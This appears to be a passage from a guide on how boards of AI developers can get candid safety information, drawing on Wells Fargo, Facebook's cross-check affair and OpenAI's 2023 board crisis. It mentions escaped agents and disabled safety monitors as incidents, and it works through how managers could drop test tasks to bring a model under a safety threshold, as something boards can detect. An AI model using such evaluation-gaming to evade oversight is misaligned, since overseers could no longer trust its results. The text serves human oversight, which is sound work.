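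Managers had known for years that something was wrong. Regional leaders complained that the sales goals were unrealistic and led staff to sell products that customers did not need. Allegations of sales abuses rose fairly steadily from 2007 until late 2013. The share of new accounts into which customers paid little or no money rose from about 10% in 2005 to more than 20% in 2012.

Nobody presented sales abuses to Wells Fargo's board as a noteworthy risk until 2014. By early 2015, managers were telling the directors that the bank's corrective measures were working. The directors discussed the subject regularly over the next two years, but the reports they received understated the scale of the abuses. They did not learn that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales abuses until September 2016, when it settled with the authorities. The dismissals took place over five years, according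 to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, an average of about 20 a week.

A report can contain bad news and still be too positive. From 2014 the Wells Fargo directors knew there was a problem and could easily have thought themselves well informed, but they didn't have the total number of misconduct cases. Other departments had handled misconduct case by case and missed the pattern too. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a series of reports that each describe one escaped agent or one disabled monitor but never include the number of such incidents this year. Directors should ask for that number and the number a year earlier.

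The board seems to have been misinformed for two different reasons. The head of the Community Bank, Carrie Tolstedt, and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. The investigators thought the two probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, so her account is missing. Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, was an optimist who sincerely believed that a few bad employees were to blame. If the board had demanded the dismissal figures, it would have exposed Tolstedt's omission but might not have changed Stumpf's mind.

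Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors' report largely ignored the board's own central role. The criticism has some force, because a newspaper had exposed improper sales practices in Los Angeles in late 2013, and the directors could have asked about them from then on without a manager raising the subject.

All three cases suggest that management's reports to boards are biased towards good news. However, people sue or investigate a board after a disaster, and almost nobody studies the reports of a company where managers told the directors about a danger and the company fixed it. The cases give a board reason to suspect that bad news is missing, but not to assume that any particular report is misleading.

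### Why a strict board may hear less

A board that responds to these problems by becoming tougher could end up knowing less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can then also monitor more intensively. Because an independent board is a tougher monitor, the chief executive may be reluctant to share information with it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the better choice. In an early draft, they also found that a board may choose to commit in advance to monitoring less.

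In a simplified example with invented numbers, a chief executive knows about a safety problem and the board does not. The chief executive would gain 3 points from the board's advice but lose 10 if the board blocked the launch.

- A lenient board blocks the launch in 20% of such cases. Telling it costs the chief executive 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average and brings 3 points of advice, for a net gain of 1. The chief executive speaks up.
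- A strict board blocks the launch in 50% of such cases. Telling it costs 5 points and brings 3, for a net loss of 2. The chief executive keeps quiet.

The lenient board therefore stops one dangerous launch in five, while the strict board stops none, because it never hears of the danger.

Now suppose that the strict board has other sources, and that a chief executive who hides a problem and gets caught loses 10 points. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding a problem loses 2 points on average, the same as reporting it. If the chance is higher, the chief executive does better by telling the board, which then stops half of the dangerous launches. The strict board, which did worse than the lenient one when managers were its only source, now does better.

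This is a theory, and it assumes a calculating chief executive who always knows the facts, so it would not explain Stumpf's optimism. It fits Toner's account of OpenAI, where independent directors say they heard little, but it does not explain why Altman would have misinformed Murati, a colleague who did not monitor him. Adams and Ferreira's case for friendly boards also rests on the value of good advice to the company, but a safety committee that hears about every danger and then defers to management would be of little use to the public.

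Even so, boards can draw some practical steps from the model. The most important is to use documents, staff and auditors as well as management reports, which raises the chance of discovering what managers leave out. A board can also make it less risky for managers to be candid, for example by announcing that it will treat a problem they report promptly as a problem to solve, and one they hide as grounds for dismissal. The announcement will only help if the board keeps to it the first time a manager brings bad news.

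A company could also split the two roles, so that one group of directors advises on strategy and another monitors safety. Managers could then ask for commercial advice without facing the monitors' scrutiny each time. But managers might also take awkward safety questions to the advisers, and the monitors would hear about them late or never. A company that tries this should require the advisers to pass on anything relevant to safety.

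### Questions to ask about a safety report

Few directors can check a technical report line by line, but they can ask how managers produced it. Four questions cover most of the ways bad news gets left out, and managers at a well-run developer should be able to answer them within a day or two.

The quickest way for directors to find out what wasn't tested is to compare the original test plan with a list of every test the team ran, including abandoned runs and reruns. In the invented example, the plan has twelve tests and the report has ten. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the directors should hear it before the launch. If engineers retrained the model after the tests, the results describe a different model, so directors should also ask whether the team tested the version the company plans to release, with the same tools and safeguards.

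A report without objections is reassuring only if somebody was in a position to object. Directors should ask who knew enough to disagree, whether those people saw the final draft, and whether they could have sent the board a note without a manager's permission. At Wells Fargo, even senior leaders in the Community Bank were often afraid to voice contrary views, so their silence was not evidence that they agreed. Directors should also ask whether any contributors have left since the last report. The employee who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports left in 2026. A standing section for disagreements, which the test team fills in and managers cannot edit, would make it easier to tell who could have objected. If that section is always empty, directors should talk to the team.

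Board members can ask for the test team's first draft alongside the final version to see what changed. Many changes will correct mistakes or early results that turned out to be wrong. The changes that deserve attention are failures that were removed, numbers replaced by adjectives, and warnings moved from the first page to an appendix. Managers should be able to say who asked for each of these changes and why. If the board asks for the first draft every time, people will edit the report knowing that members may read the original. The test team may then start to write more cautious first drafts, or managers may give their comments by phone. A member who suspects this can ask the team what it would have written if nobody else had reviewed the report.

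Managers can bring a model below a safety threshold by changing the test. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 22 of 40, or 55%. Managers could raise the threshold to 60%, but a careful director would probably notice. They could also drop ten tasks as outdated. If the model had completed eight of those ten, its score would fall to 14 out of 30, or 47%, and managers could truthfully report that it was below the threshold. The ten tasks may really have been outdated, so the change alone does not prove bad faith. The board should ask for the new model's score under both the old and new rules, the date of each change, and the name of the person who approved it. It should be most sceptical of changes made after someone had seen the results.

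## Requesting documents

Management reports contain what managers decided to tell the board. Board members can check the reports against the underlying records, but only if managers don't also choose which records the board sees. A board that asks for "the safety tests on the new model" and accepts whatever arrives may get only documents that repeat what the management report said. The procedure below works whether the right to request documents comes from a statute, a committee's terms or a contract.

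### From an index to a sample

Members should begin by asking for an index of all existing records, including those they have never heard of. Staff should export it from the systems that hold the records, because someone typing a list from memory will leave out whatever they forget or would rather not disclose. Many incident systems number their entries in order. If the numbers run from 1 to 400 and the list has 391 entries, a member with no technical training can ask about the missing nine.

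The board can then ask for particular originals by name. "Please send information on the hacking tests" lets managers decide what counts as information. "Please send the complete log of run 14, with the instructions and tools the testers gave the model" leaves them much less room. Four kinds of record are especially useful to a safety committee:

- Test logs, which record what the model did before anyone interpreted it.
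- Incident tickets, the entries staff open when something goes wrong. They show when staff noticed a problem, how serious they thought it was, and whether someone later lowered the rating.
- Drafts of reports and release decisions.
- Written dissents, along with any replies.

Every request needs a deadline, because a late answer can have the same effect as a refusal. In late 2020 Meta's Oversight Board sent Facebook's lawyers a shortlist of cases to check for legal obstacles. They found none, but they replied on one case several weeks after the agreed date, so the board dropped it, according to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*. After other late replies, the board and Facebook agreed on deadlines that vary with the number of questions. A committee that can halt a release can simply wait for the documents before starting its review.

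The board should also keep a register of refusals, with the date, the reason and anything managers offered instead. A single refusal often looks reasonable, and members can see a pattern only when they read a year's refusals together. The Oversight Board's annual report for 2021, for example, gives Meta's reason for each of the 19 questions the company left unanswered. In four cases, Meta said that a user's earlier behaviour on the platform was irrelevant. A board that sees a reason repeated can settle the point in its terms with the company instead of arguing about it in every case.

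When there are too many files to read, members should choose a sample themselves. If staff wrongly closed 20 of 400 incident tickets as harmless, a member who reads 30 tickets at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and a member who reads 60 has about a 96% chance. If managers choose the 30, the chance could be zero. Random sampling works well for finding recurring problems, but it would probably miss a single disaster, since any one ticket has only a 7.5% chance of being among the 30. The board should therefore read every ticket that staff rated as severe and sample the rest. It should pick the ticket numbers after the index arrives, so that nobody can tidy the selected files beforehand.

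The Oversight Board's early cases suggest that an overseer can uncover many errors when it chooses which cases to examine. From October 2020 to March 2021, the board shortlisted 66 user appeals. When Facebook reviewed them again, it concluded that it had decided 26 (39%) wrongly. The board selected the cases by its own criteria, not at random, so 39% is not Facebook's overall error rate. Facebook had already closed these cases, and it found the mistakes only after the board selected them.

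### What silence tells a board

Managers sometimes stay silent about a result instead of handing it over or refusing to. Economists have studied what an outsider should conclude from this silence, usually in cases where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that, under certain conditions, people can't hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose a model can score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 on a safety test, each score is equally likely, and managers can hide a score but not fake one. If they always kept quiet, the board would assume the average, 50, so managers with a 75 or a 100 would do better to show it. Once they do, a hidden score can only be 0, 25 or 50, which average 25, so managers with a 50 show it too. That leaves 0 and 25,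 which average 12.5, so managers with a 25 also show it. Only managers with a 0 gain nothing by disclosing it, so the board can infer that a hidden score is 0.

The argument depends on the board knowing that managers have a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops that assumption. If managers may have no result, those with bad news can stay silent, and the board can't tell them from those with nothing to report.

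How well managers can hide failures depends on how often they have test results. In the table below, 20 of 100 models would fail a test. Managers show every pass they know about and hide every failure. They have results for 90% of the models in one column and 30% in the other.

| | Results held for 90% | Results held for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that managers show | 72 | 24 |
| Would pass, but managers hold no result | 8 | 56 |
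| Failures that managers hide | 18 | 6 |
| Would fail, but managers hold no result | 2 | 14 |
| Chance of failure, given silence | 20 of 28 (71%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |

Managers' silence is alarming at a developer that tests nearly everything, but at one that tests little, it raises the estimated chance of failure only from 20% to 26%, which a board could easily dismiss. Yet managers in both columns are hiding every failure they know about.

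The index removes much of this uncertainty. If it shows that the test took place and managers still don't produce the result, the model failed, in either column. If it shows that nobody ran the test, the chance of failure goes back to 20%, and the board knows to ask for the test. Members should therefore find out which tests the developer ran before they argue about any result.

Real companies also keep quiet about good news, because of trade secrets, privacy or plain disorganisation. If managers in the first column showed only half of the passes they knew about, they would be silent about 64 models instead of 28, and the chance of failure among those models would drop from 71% to 31%. When a company is secretive about everything, its silence on any one subject is harder to interpret. A standing rule that managers send every result, good or bad, stops them from hiding failures among withheld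 passes.

If the board treats a missing result as a failure, the index also gives managers who expect a bad result a reason not to run the test. The board should agree on the list of tests before anyone has seen the model perform, and treat a missing test as a reason to wait.

### How often boards ask

Most boards seem to ask for more information only occasionally. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyzes the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed.

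The same minutes show that the boards relied heavily on what managers presented. They considered only one option on 99% of the issues. They disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time, about a third as often as they asked for information. But in 63% of meetings, they asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or declined to vote with the chief executive at least once.

Eleven partly state-owned companies in one country are a small and unusual sample, and secretaries may not have written down every question. It is also unclear how high the 8% figure should be, since a board with excellent papers has less to ask about. The figure is still a useful comparison for a safety committee, which should have a good explanation if it reviews complicated models and asks for additional material less often than these boards did.

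In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's SSC had made two formal requests to delay a model, and that "many other times" the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before a final review, which had also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, found the testimony encouraging but noted that details of when and why the committee used its powers were missing.

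The second part of Kolter's answer is more interesting for other boards. A request for data slowed a release without any formal order to stop, presumably because the review could not finish until the data arrived. The prospect of such a delay gives managers a strong reason to reply quickly. The delay could also mean that papers often reached the committee incomplete, or that members wanted tests nobody had planned. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and outsiders would learn far more from a list of the requests, with dates and the length of each delay, than from his summary.

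### What Facebook told the Oversight Board

The cross-check affair is the best-documented case of a company answering an external board's questions while leaving out much of what the board needed. Facebook normally removed posts it judged to break its rules, but if the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while staff reviewed it again.

The Oversight Board learned of Facebook's additional review system during the Trump case only because it asked whether his page or account had gone through ordinary content moderation. Facebook replied that it gave some "high profile" accounts an additional internal review to reduce mistakes, and that it had never had a more permissive general rule for political leaders. It didn't mention that some of these accounts' posts never got the additional review and stayed up.

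In its May 2021 decision, the board recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and report how often the system made mistakes compared with ordinary moderation. Facebook said it was implementing the first recommendation fully, but the explanation it published gave no real criteria for choosing accounts. It rejected the second, saying that its measurement systems were not designed for "the small number of decisions" that went through cross-check.

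On September 13, 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. The newspaper reported that Facebook's cross-check program had grown to include at least 5.8 million users in 2020. According to a 2019 internal review, staff never looked at up to 90% of the reports about posts in the system. Some prominent users had 24 hours to delete an offending post without penalty. Some employees considered exempting accounts "not publicly defensible".

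The board publicly demanded an explanation, and Facebook briefed it the next day. The company conceded that it should not have written "small number". It was completing just under 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, which could add up to more than three million a year. Facebook's staff may well have thought of this as small, since it is about 0.01% of the roughly 100 million enforcement attempts a day that Meta later reported. But the board had asked about the fairness of a system for powerful people, and that percentage was irrelevant to whether the system was fair.

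Facebook disputed other parts of the story. It said that its moderators were now reviewing 84% of the reported content in the system, and that the leaked figures came from an analysis of anecdotal cases that fell short of its standard for publication. Board members replied that Facebook could have told them this research existed when they asked for error rates. A company asked for data can truthfully say that it has no reliable figure when it has a rough one that it would rather not show.

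In October 2021 the board concluded that the Facebook team responsible for informing it had sometimes failed to provide relevant information and at other times had given incomplete information. Haugen said the company had repeatedly "lied" to the board. The board did not go that far in its published finding, and it acknowledged that it had never directly asked how large cross-check was.

Its counts of answered questions looked respectable throughout:

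| Questions to the company | Asked | Answered | Partly answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions published by June 2021 | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 | 14 |
| All decisions published in 2021 | 313 | 270 (86%) | 24 | 19 |
| Review of cross-check, 2021–2022 | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 | 5 |

The second row includes the first, which covers the period when Facebook was leaving cross-check out. Seven of the 19 unanswered questions for 2021 came from the Trump case, including one about whether politicians or their staff had contacted the company about Trump's suspension. The percentage alone doesn't show how many of the refusals fell in the board's most politically sensitive case.

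Facebook asked the Oversight Board for a full review of cross-check 15 days after the first story appeared. It also agreed to give the board the documents behind the press reports and, from then on, to volunteer wider context relevant to the board's cases. The board published its findings in December 2022 in *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*.

This time the board got much more information. Meta disclosed that decisions about users on its lists took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One post had waited 222 days. In 2021 the company had denied exempting any accounts from its rules. It now described "technical corrections", automatic exceptions that stopped a particular rule from being enforced against a particular account, and said it applied about a thousand of them a day. It admitted that different teams had in the past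 given the same account several of these exceptions, which together shielded it from a wide variety of penalties, and called this inadvertent.

But the board never got the list of people on cross-check, although it asked repeatedly. Meta said that sharing it would violate users' privacy. Almost five months after the first request, Meta sent a version with only details such as each account's country, language and type. Even those details were missing for a quarter of the Instagram accounts. The board could not tell whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they criticised. After taking legal advice, the board believed that Meta could have disclosed more while still protecting privacy.

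Of the board's 32 recommendations, Meta agreed in March 2023 to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, said it was still assessing one, and rejected five, according to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021, later updated). Meta promised to have senior officials brief the board on progress twice a year but still refused to reveal who was in the programme, citing security. The Oversight Board later reported that the list of exemptions had shrunk by more than half and that Meta had cleared its backlog of posts awaiting review. In March 2025 the teams running cross-check asked for the board's views on extending it to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

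These are real improvements, but the board's requests alone did not produce them. The board had asked for error rates in May 2021, and Facebook brushed off the request. Facebook became more open only after Haugen's documents gave the board something specific to ask about and the public a reason to care about the answer.

### Why requests fail

A company's answer can be too narrow, as Facebook's first answer about cross-check was. Members can reduce this risk by adding a general question to each set of specific ones: "What else does the company know that could change our view of this?" A named manager should answer in writing and sign the answer, because someone willing to leave out an awkward fact may still hesitate to sign a statement that there isn't one.

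Other companies send too much. At a page a minute, 10,000 pages take about 167 hours to read, which is more than a year's work for a member who gives the board two hours a week. A board that asked for everything is in an awkward position to complain about the volume. It can instead ask the people who did the work which ten documents worried them most, then read those and a random sample of the rest. Software can help search the remainder, but the board should not rely on managers to choose the search terms.

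A company may also refuse a request because of legal privilege, which Meta cited among its reasons for leaving questions in the Trump case unanswered. Such a refusal can be honest, because an external board has a weaker claim to the company's legal advice than a director does, and a company that shares its lawyers' advice with outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. But in the United States, privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A test log does not become privileged because someone sends a copy to the legal department. Members should ask for the log itself, and for a list of any documents that managers are withholding as privileged, with the date, author and general subject of each.

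Managers may have genuine privacy or security reasons to refuse a request, so the board should suggest ways to share the document that address them. Managers could replace names with codes, or let one board member read the file in the company's office without taking a copy. If they reject every such arrangement, they probably have other reasons for refusing too.

The hardest failure to deal with is when nobody made a record. When the Oversight Board asked why moderators had read a post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, as a call for support, Meta could not say, because it did not require moderators to write down their reasons. In the same case, Meta had lost a policy exception for three years and said it could not feasibly work out how many posts it had wrongly removed during that time. During the cross-check review, the board asked whether users in the programme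 received lighter penalties. Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the question. The board complained that the company had either chosen not to track this or failed to disclose it, and members could not tell which. Dye described the same uncertainty, but an index would not have resolved it here, because an index cannot list a study that nobody did.

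In such cases, a board can do little about past decisions, but it can require staff to keep the record from now on. At an AI developer, staff might write a dated note whenever someone overrides a safety warning, giving the reason and the name of the person who approved the override. The note should take only a couple of minutes to write, or staff will skip it when they are busy. For decisions that nobody wrote down, board members have to ask the people who were there, preferably before they forget or leave.

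## Talking to employees

Employees can tell a board things that nobody wrote down, such as why they overrode a safety warning. Talking to them also helps a board learn which records to ask for. An employee who handled celebrities' posts at Facebook might have mentioned the cross-check program to the Oversight Board within minutes, because it was part of the job.

But employees also have friends, rivals and shares in the company, and they often repeat hearsay. The evidence OpenAI's directors received before they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had both the strengths and weaknesses of employee accounts.

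### Forms of informal access

The simplest way for a board to get information from employees is to talk to one with no manager present. Employees will say things in conversation that they would not put in a document a lawyer might read, such as "the model passed, but I don't trust the test".

A board member can also sit in on a team's meetings. Schuett and colleagues call such members liaisons and suggest they could join research projects or other parts of the company. A liaison hears the team argue over a problem before anyone has decided how to describe it to the board. Boards can also invite employees to their own meetings. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI, regularly brings engineers into its working groups.

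People may behave differently when a board member is present. *Can Adverse Effects of Private Management-Investor Meetings Be Mitigated by Board Independence?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes Chinese data showing less insider trading around companies' private meetings with investors when outside directors attended. That may be good for the company, but a board liaison who has the same effect on a team won't see how it behaves when the liaison is absent.

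Office visits let board members meet employees they would not have thought to invite. Members can get answers faster from a few trusted contacts, whom they can phone the day a worrying report arrives.

British boards have tried more formal ways of hearing from staff. The UK's corporate governance code lets them use a director drawn from the workforce, a designated non-executive director, an advisory panel or some alternative. Companies that chose an alternative have tended to rely on the site visits and staff meetings they already had, according to ICAEW's *FRC corporate governance research tackles priority areas*. Research summarised in *Corporate Governance Research Summary* (2021), from the FRC, the UK's governance regulator, found that a non-executive director working with a panel was often best, and that boards must be clear about what they want to learn. Similarly, one member of an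 AI developer's safety committee could meet a panel of test engineers every quarter. Because the meetings would be routine, attending one would not mark an engineer out as a complainer.

Talking to employees is easier for members of an internal board, who already know people around the company. An outsider may need an appointment and a visitor's pass, and the employee may need assurance that the conversation does not break a confidentiality agreement. Yet employees may be more guarded with an insider who has power over their careers. For example, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs its internal council, and few junior engineers would see a conversation with someone that senior as informal.

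### What visits teach directors

The best evidence on visits comes from other industries. Chinese listed companies must disclose their independent directors' site visits and opinions on company decisions. *Do corporate site visits affect the informational role of independent directors?* (Cao, Wang and Lee, 2024) uses these records to compare directors who made visits with those who did not. The visitors acquired more company-specific information and passed more of it on to the market. The difference was larger in companies with complex information environments and among directors who knew less than the company's insiders, which would describe most outside members of an AI safety committee. However, directors who choose to make visits probably also read board papers more carefully, so the visits may not explain the whole difference.

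Companies can also change their behaviour to impress visitors. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wei, Xue and colleagues, 2026) matched 30,948 investor visits to Chinese companies between 2012 and 2019 with daily satellite-based estimates of air pollution around 2,366 factory sites. Pollution began to fall two days before the investors came, was lowest on the day of the visit and then returned to its usual level. The drop was about 16% of the sample average. Pollution did not drop when investors met the company online, or around the company's factories that they did not visit, so weather or company news is an unlikely explanation. Heat readings suggested that production had continued, so the factories had probably just turned up their filters.

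The effect was strongest at highly valued companies with good governance ratings, so a company's reputation for being well run does not protect against it. An AI developer could stage a visit even more easily, by postponing an awkward meeting until the day after the board member left. Members should make some visits at short notice and ask to attend the team's normal weekly meeting instead of a presentation.

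Hospitals have run experiments on a similar practice, in which executives visit wards to ask staff about safety. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, randomly assigned 11 units of a teaching hospital to receive three visits each and 12 units to receive none. Afterwards, nurses in the two groups rated their unit's attitude to safety almost identically, at 78.33 and 77.93 out of 100. Nurses in the visited units who had attended a session gave higher ratings than nurses in the other units who had attended none (81.01 against 74.88). But attendance was voluntary, and more contented nurses may have been more likely to attend. If so, a board member who meets only volunteers could get too favourable an impression.

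*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) studied a larger programme in which senior managers at 19 randomly chosen hospitals visited 56 work areas over 18 months. The visits and staff meetings brought up 1,245 safety problems, about 22 per area. Yet on average the programme lowered nurses' opinions of their area's performance, relative to those of nurses at other hospitals. Results were better where the hospital solved more of the easy problems, and where a senior manager was responsible for getting problems fixed.

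Both trials measured nurses' opinions, not how much the executives learned. Still, employees who report a problem and see nothing happen have less reason to report the next one. A board often can't fix a problem itself, but it can tell the employee what it did with the information.

### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director of its nonprofit, so the other directors could hear about the company from a fellow director who worked there. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman was when Sutskever contacted her to confide some concerns, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever then talked with the three independent directors: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots, and he prepared the 52-page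 memo.

In a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) on October 1, 2025, Sutskever explained how he had put the memo together. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman became aware of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

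OpenAI's lawyer went through parts of the memo and asked its author how he knew what he had written. The last column of the table lists places where the directors might have looked for confirmation.

| Subject of the claim | How Sutskever knew | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly first-hand | Pachocki |
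| Altman misstated the view of Jason Kwon, the head of legal, on whether a model needed DSB review | From Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Why Altman had left an earlier job | From Murati, who had spoken to another executive, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap, then the earlier employer |
| How OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had left an earlier job | From Murati | Brockman, then the earlier employer |

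Sutskever had not asked Kwon, Lightcap or Brockman about these claims. When the lawyer asked why he had not checked with Brockman, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the dispute over legal clearance, had gone through DSB review. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only second-hand. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, and Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. The other directors may have made enquiries without telling him.

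The directors had good reason to be discreet. A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading colleagues and playing them off against one another risks revealing its enquiry whenever it calls one of them. Sutskever had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, and a warning might have given Altman time to win some of them over.

But the memo relied heavily on one person, Murati, who was not a neutral source. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors had other grounds for their decision besides the memo, including what Altman had not told them about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund. Even so, they could have checked some of the memo's claims without alerting anyone. They could have asked for a list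 of every model the DSB had reviewed that year, which would have looked routine and would not have revealed Murati as a source. If GPT-4 Turbo had been missing, they could have asked why. They could have left the call to Kwon until just before the vote, when Altman would have had little time to react.

The memo may still be accurate despite the weak checking, and Murati later stood by under oath what she had said about the legal clearance. Sutskever told the lawyer that he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

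Sutskever also misjudged his colleagues, whom he had not expected to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal either way. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Murati worked for Altman's return. Sutskever signed a letter supporting his return because he wanted to save the company, Fortune (2026) reported. The directors' two main sources inside the company had wanted the board to act, or had at least discussed it, but within days both wanted the decision reversed.

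### Why staff can mislead in either direction

Board members tend to go back to people who were helpful last time, and a worried member is likely to find worried employees more helpful. Suppose 200 people work on a model and 30 of them (15%) think it is unsafe to launch. A member's trusted contact is one of the 30 and introduces four friends who feel the same. The member has now heard from five people who all oppose the launch. If a manager had arranged the meetings instead, all five might have been happy with it. In either case, the member would be confident but mistaken about how the team feels.

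Factions add to the bias in what employees tell a board, because people in a dispute want the board on their side. One part of Sutskever's memo dealt with an old conflict over who would run OpenAI's research, and he named himself in its heading as one of the parties. An employee in that position may be right about the facts but leave out whatever helps the other side. Loyalty to a manager or team can also keep employees quiet about a problem they have seen.

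Employees usually have a financial reason to give the board good news. Those who own shares could lose a great deal if a safety warning delays a launch or a stock-market listing, and former employees often still own theirs. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, Reuters reported. He already had a stake in 2023 when he recommended that the board dismiss the chief executive, which counts in favour of his sincerity. The letter that 700 employees signed is harder to interpret. Some may have admired Altman, while others may have feared for their jobs or their shares, and a board could not tell from the signatures who had which motive.

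Even a candid employee with no stake in the outcome may see only one team's work. An engineer who finds a serious flaw may not know that another team has already built a safeguard against it, and may alarm the board needlessly. Another employee whose tests all passed may assume that everyone else's did too.

### How to conduct the interviews

A board should first decide whether it wants to know how widespread a concern is or whether a particular event happened. To find out how widespread a concern is, it should interview people picked at random from a full staff list that includes contractors and recent leavers. In the example above, ten random interviews would on average include one or two people who oppose the launch, which is much closer to the truth than five out of five or none.

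Random interviews, like random samples of documents, will probably miss a rare event, so the board should also interview people named in the test logs and incident tickets. One engineer who saw a dangerous fault matters more than 199 colleagues who did not, so members should not settle a factual question by counting opinions.

Everyone should get the same core questions, because a member who asks one engineer "What worries you?" and another "Is everything on track?" can't compare the answers. *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level* likewise recommends specific questions in a structured format for hospital visits. The executives in the trial by Thomas and colleagues asked about near misses, recent harm and what was likely to cause the next harm. A set for an AI developer might be:

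- What near misses have you seen since the last release?
- Which test result do you trust least, and why?
- Has anyone dropped, repeated or changed a test since the results came in?
- What should the board have asked about but didn't?
- Who would disagree with what you have just told me?

The last question gets the member out of a circle of like-minded contacts. Members should interview at least some of the people it produces.

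After each important statement, the board member should ask "How do you know?" and mark the answer as first-hand or second-hand. If it is second-hand, the member should trace it back, person by person, to someone who saw the event or a record of it. Suppose three engineers say that somebody switched off a safety monitor during a test, but two of them heard it from the third, who read it in a message from the person running the test. The board then has only one source, and it can ask for the message and the monitor's log.

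Murati's account of what Altman told her was first-hand, but that did not make her a first-hand source on whether the DSB had reviewed the model. Members should mark each statement separately, because the same person can be a much better source on one point than on another.

When asking questions could alert someone who might destroy evidence or pressure witnesses, the board should secure the records first and speak to that person last. It should still speak to them before it decides, unless waiting would be dangerous, because they may have an innocent explanation that nobody else knows. Interviewing a dozen people also gives some protection to whoever raised the concern, because managers who might retaliate will find it harder to work out who said what.

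Ten 45-minute interviews take seven and a half hours, not counting the time needed to trace claims. That is nearly four weeks' work for a member who gives the board two hours a week. A board without its own staff could interview three or four people before each major release, choosing at least one at random and one from the test logs, and do all ten interviews only when there is a serious allegation.

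## Handling whistleblower reports

Interviews reach only the employees a board thinks to approach, but a whistleblower report can alert it to something it had no reason to ask about. Frances Haugen's documents did this for Meta's Oversight Board, but only after they appeared in a newspaper. Many employees who report a concern use a channel their employer runs, so managers may be able to change or stop the report before any board member sees it.

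### From the employee to the board

Suppose an engineer learns that someone switched off a safety monitor for six hours during a test. Her manager tells her to drop the subject, and she decides to report it.

A whistleblower first has to find a channel she trusts, such as an outside firm's hotline, a web form, a named officer or a board member's email address. If every contact works for her manager's boss, she may give up, and the board will never learn of her concern. Board members can check a channel by sending a test report through it and timing how long it takes to reach them.

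Whoever receives the report writes an entry in a log, a step called intake. A personnel officer might record this report as "dispute with manager", which is accurate but leaves out the monitor. The board should therefore be able to read the reporter's own words as well as the log entry.

The next step is triage, which means deciding how urgent a report is and who will look into it. Urgency depends on how much harm the problem could do as well as how credible the report is. Say one report has a 90% chance of being right about a problem that would do 1 unit of harm, and another has a 10% chance of being right about a problem that would do 100. Ignoring the first would lead to 0.9 units of harm on average and ignoring the second would lead to 10, but someone who sorts by credibility alone would leave the second until last.

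The company then investigates. The head of testing probably knows the most about monitors, but also supervises the person who switched this one off. Nobody named in the report, or working for someone named in it, should run the investigation, but these people can explain the technical side to the investigator.

Finally, the investigator tells the engineer the result. A finding that the monitor is working may be true and still not explain the six hours. The engineer may be the only person who would notice that gap, so the board should see her reply alongside the finding before anyone closes the case. An anonymous reporter can also reply if the channel issues a case number and a password.

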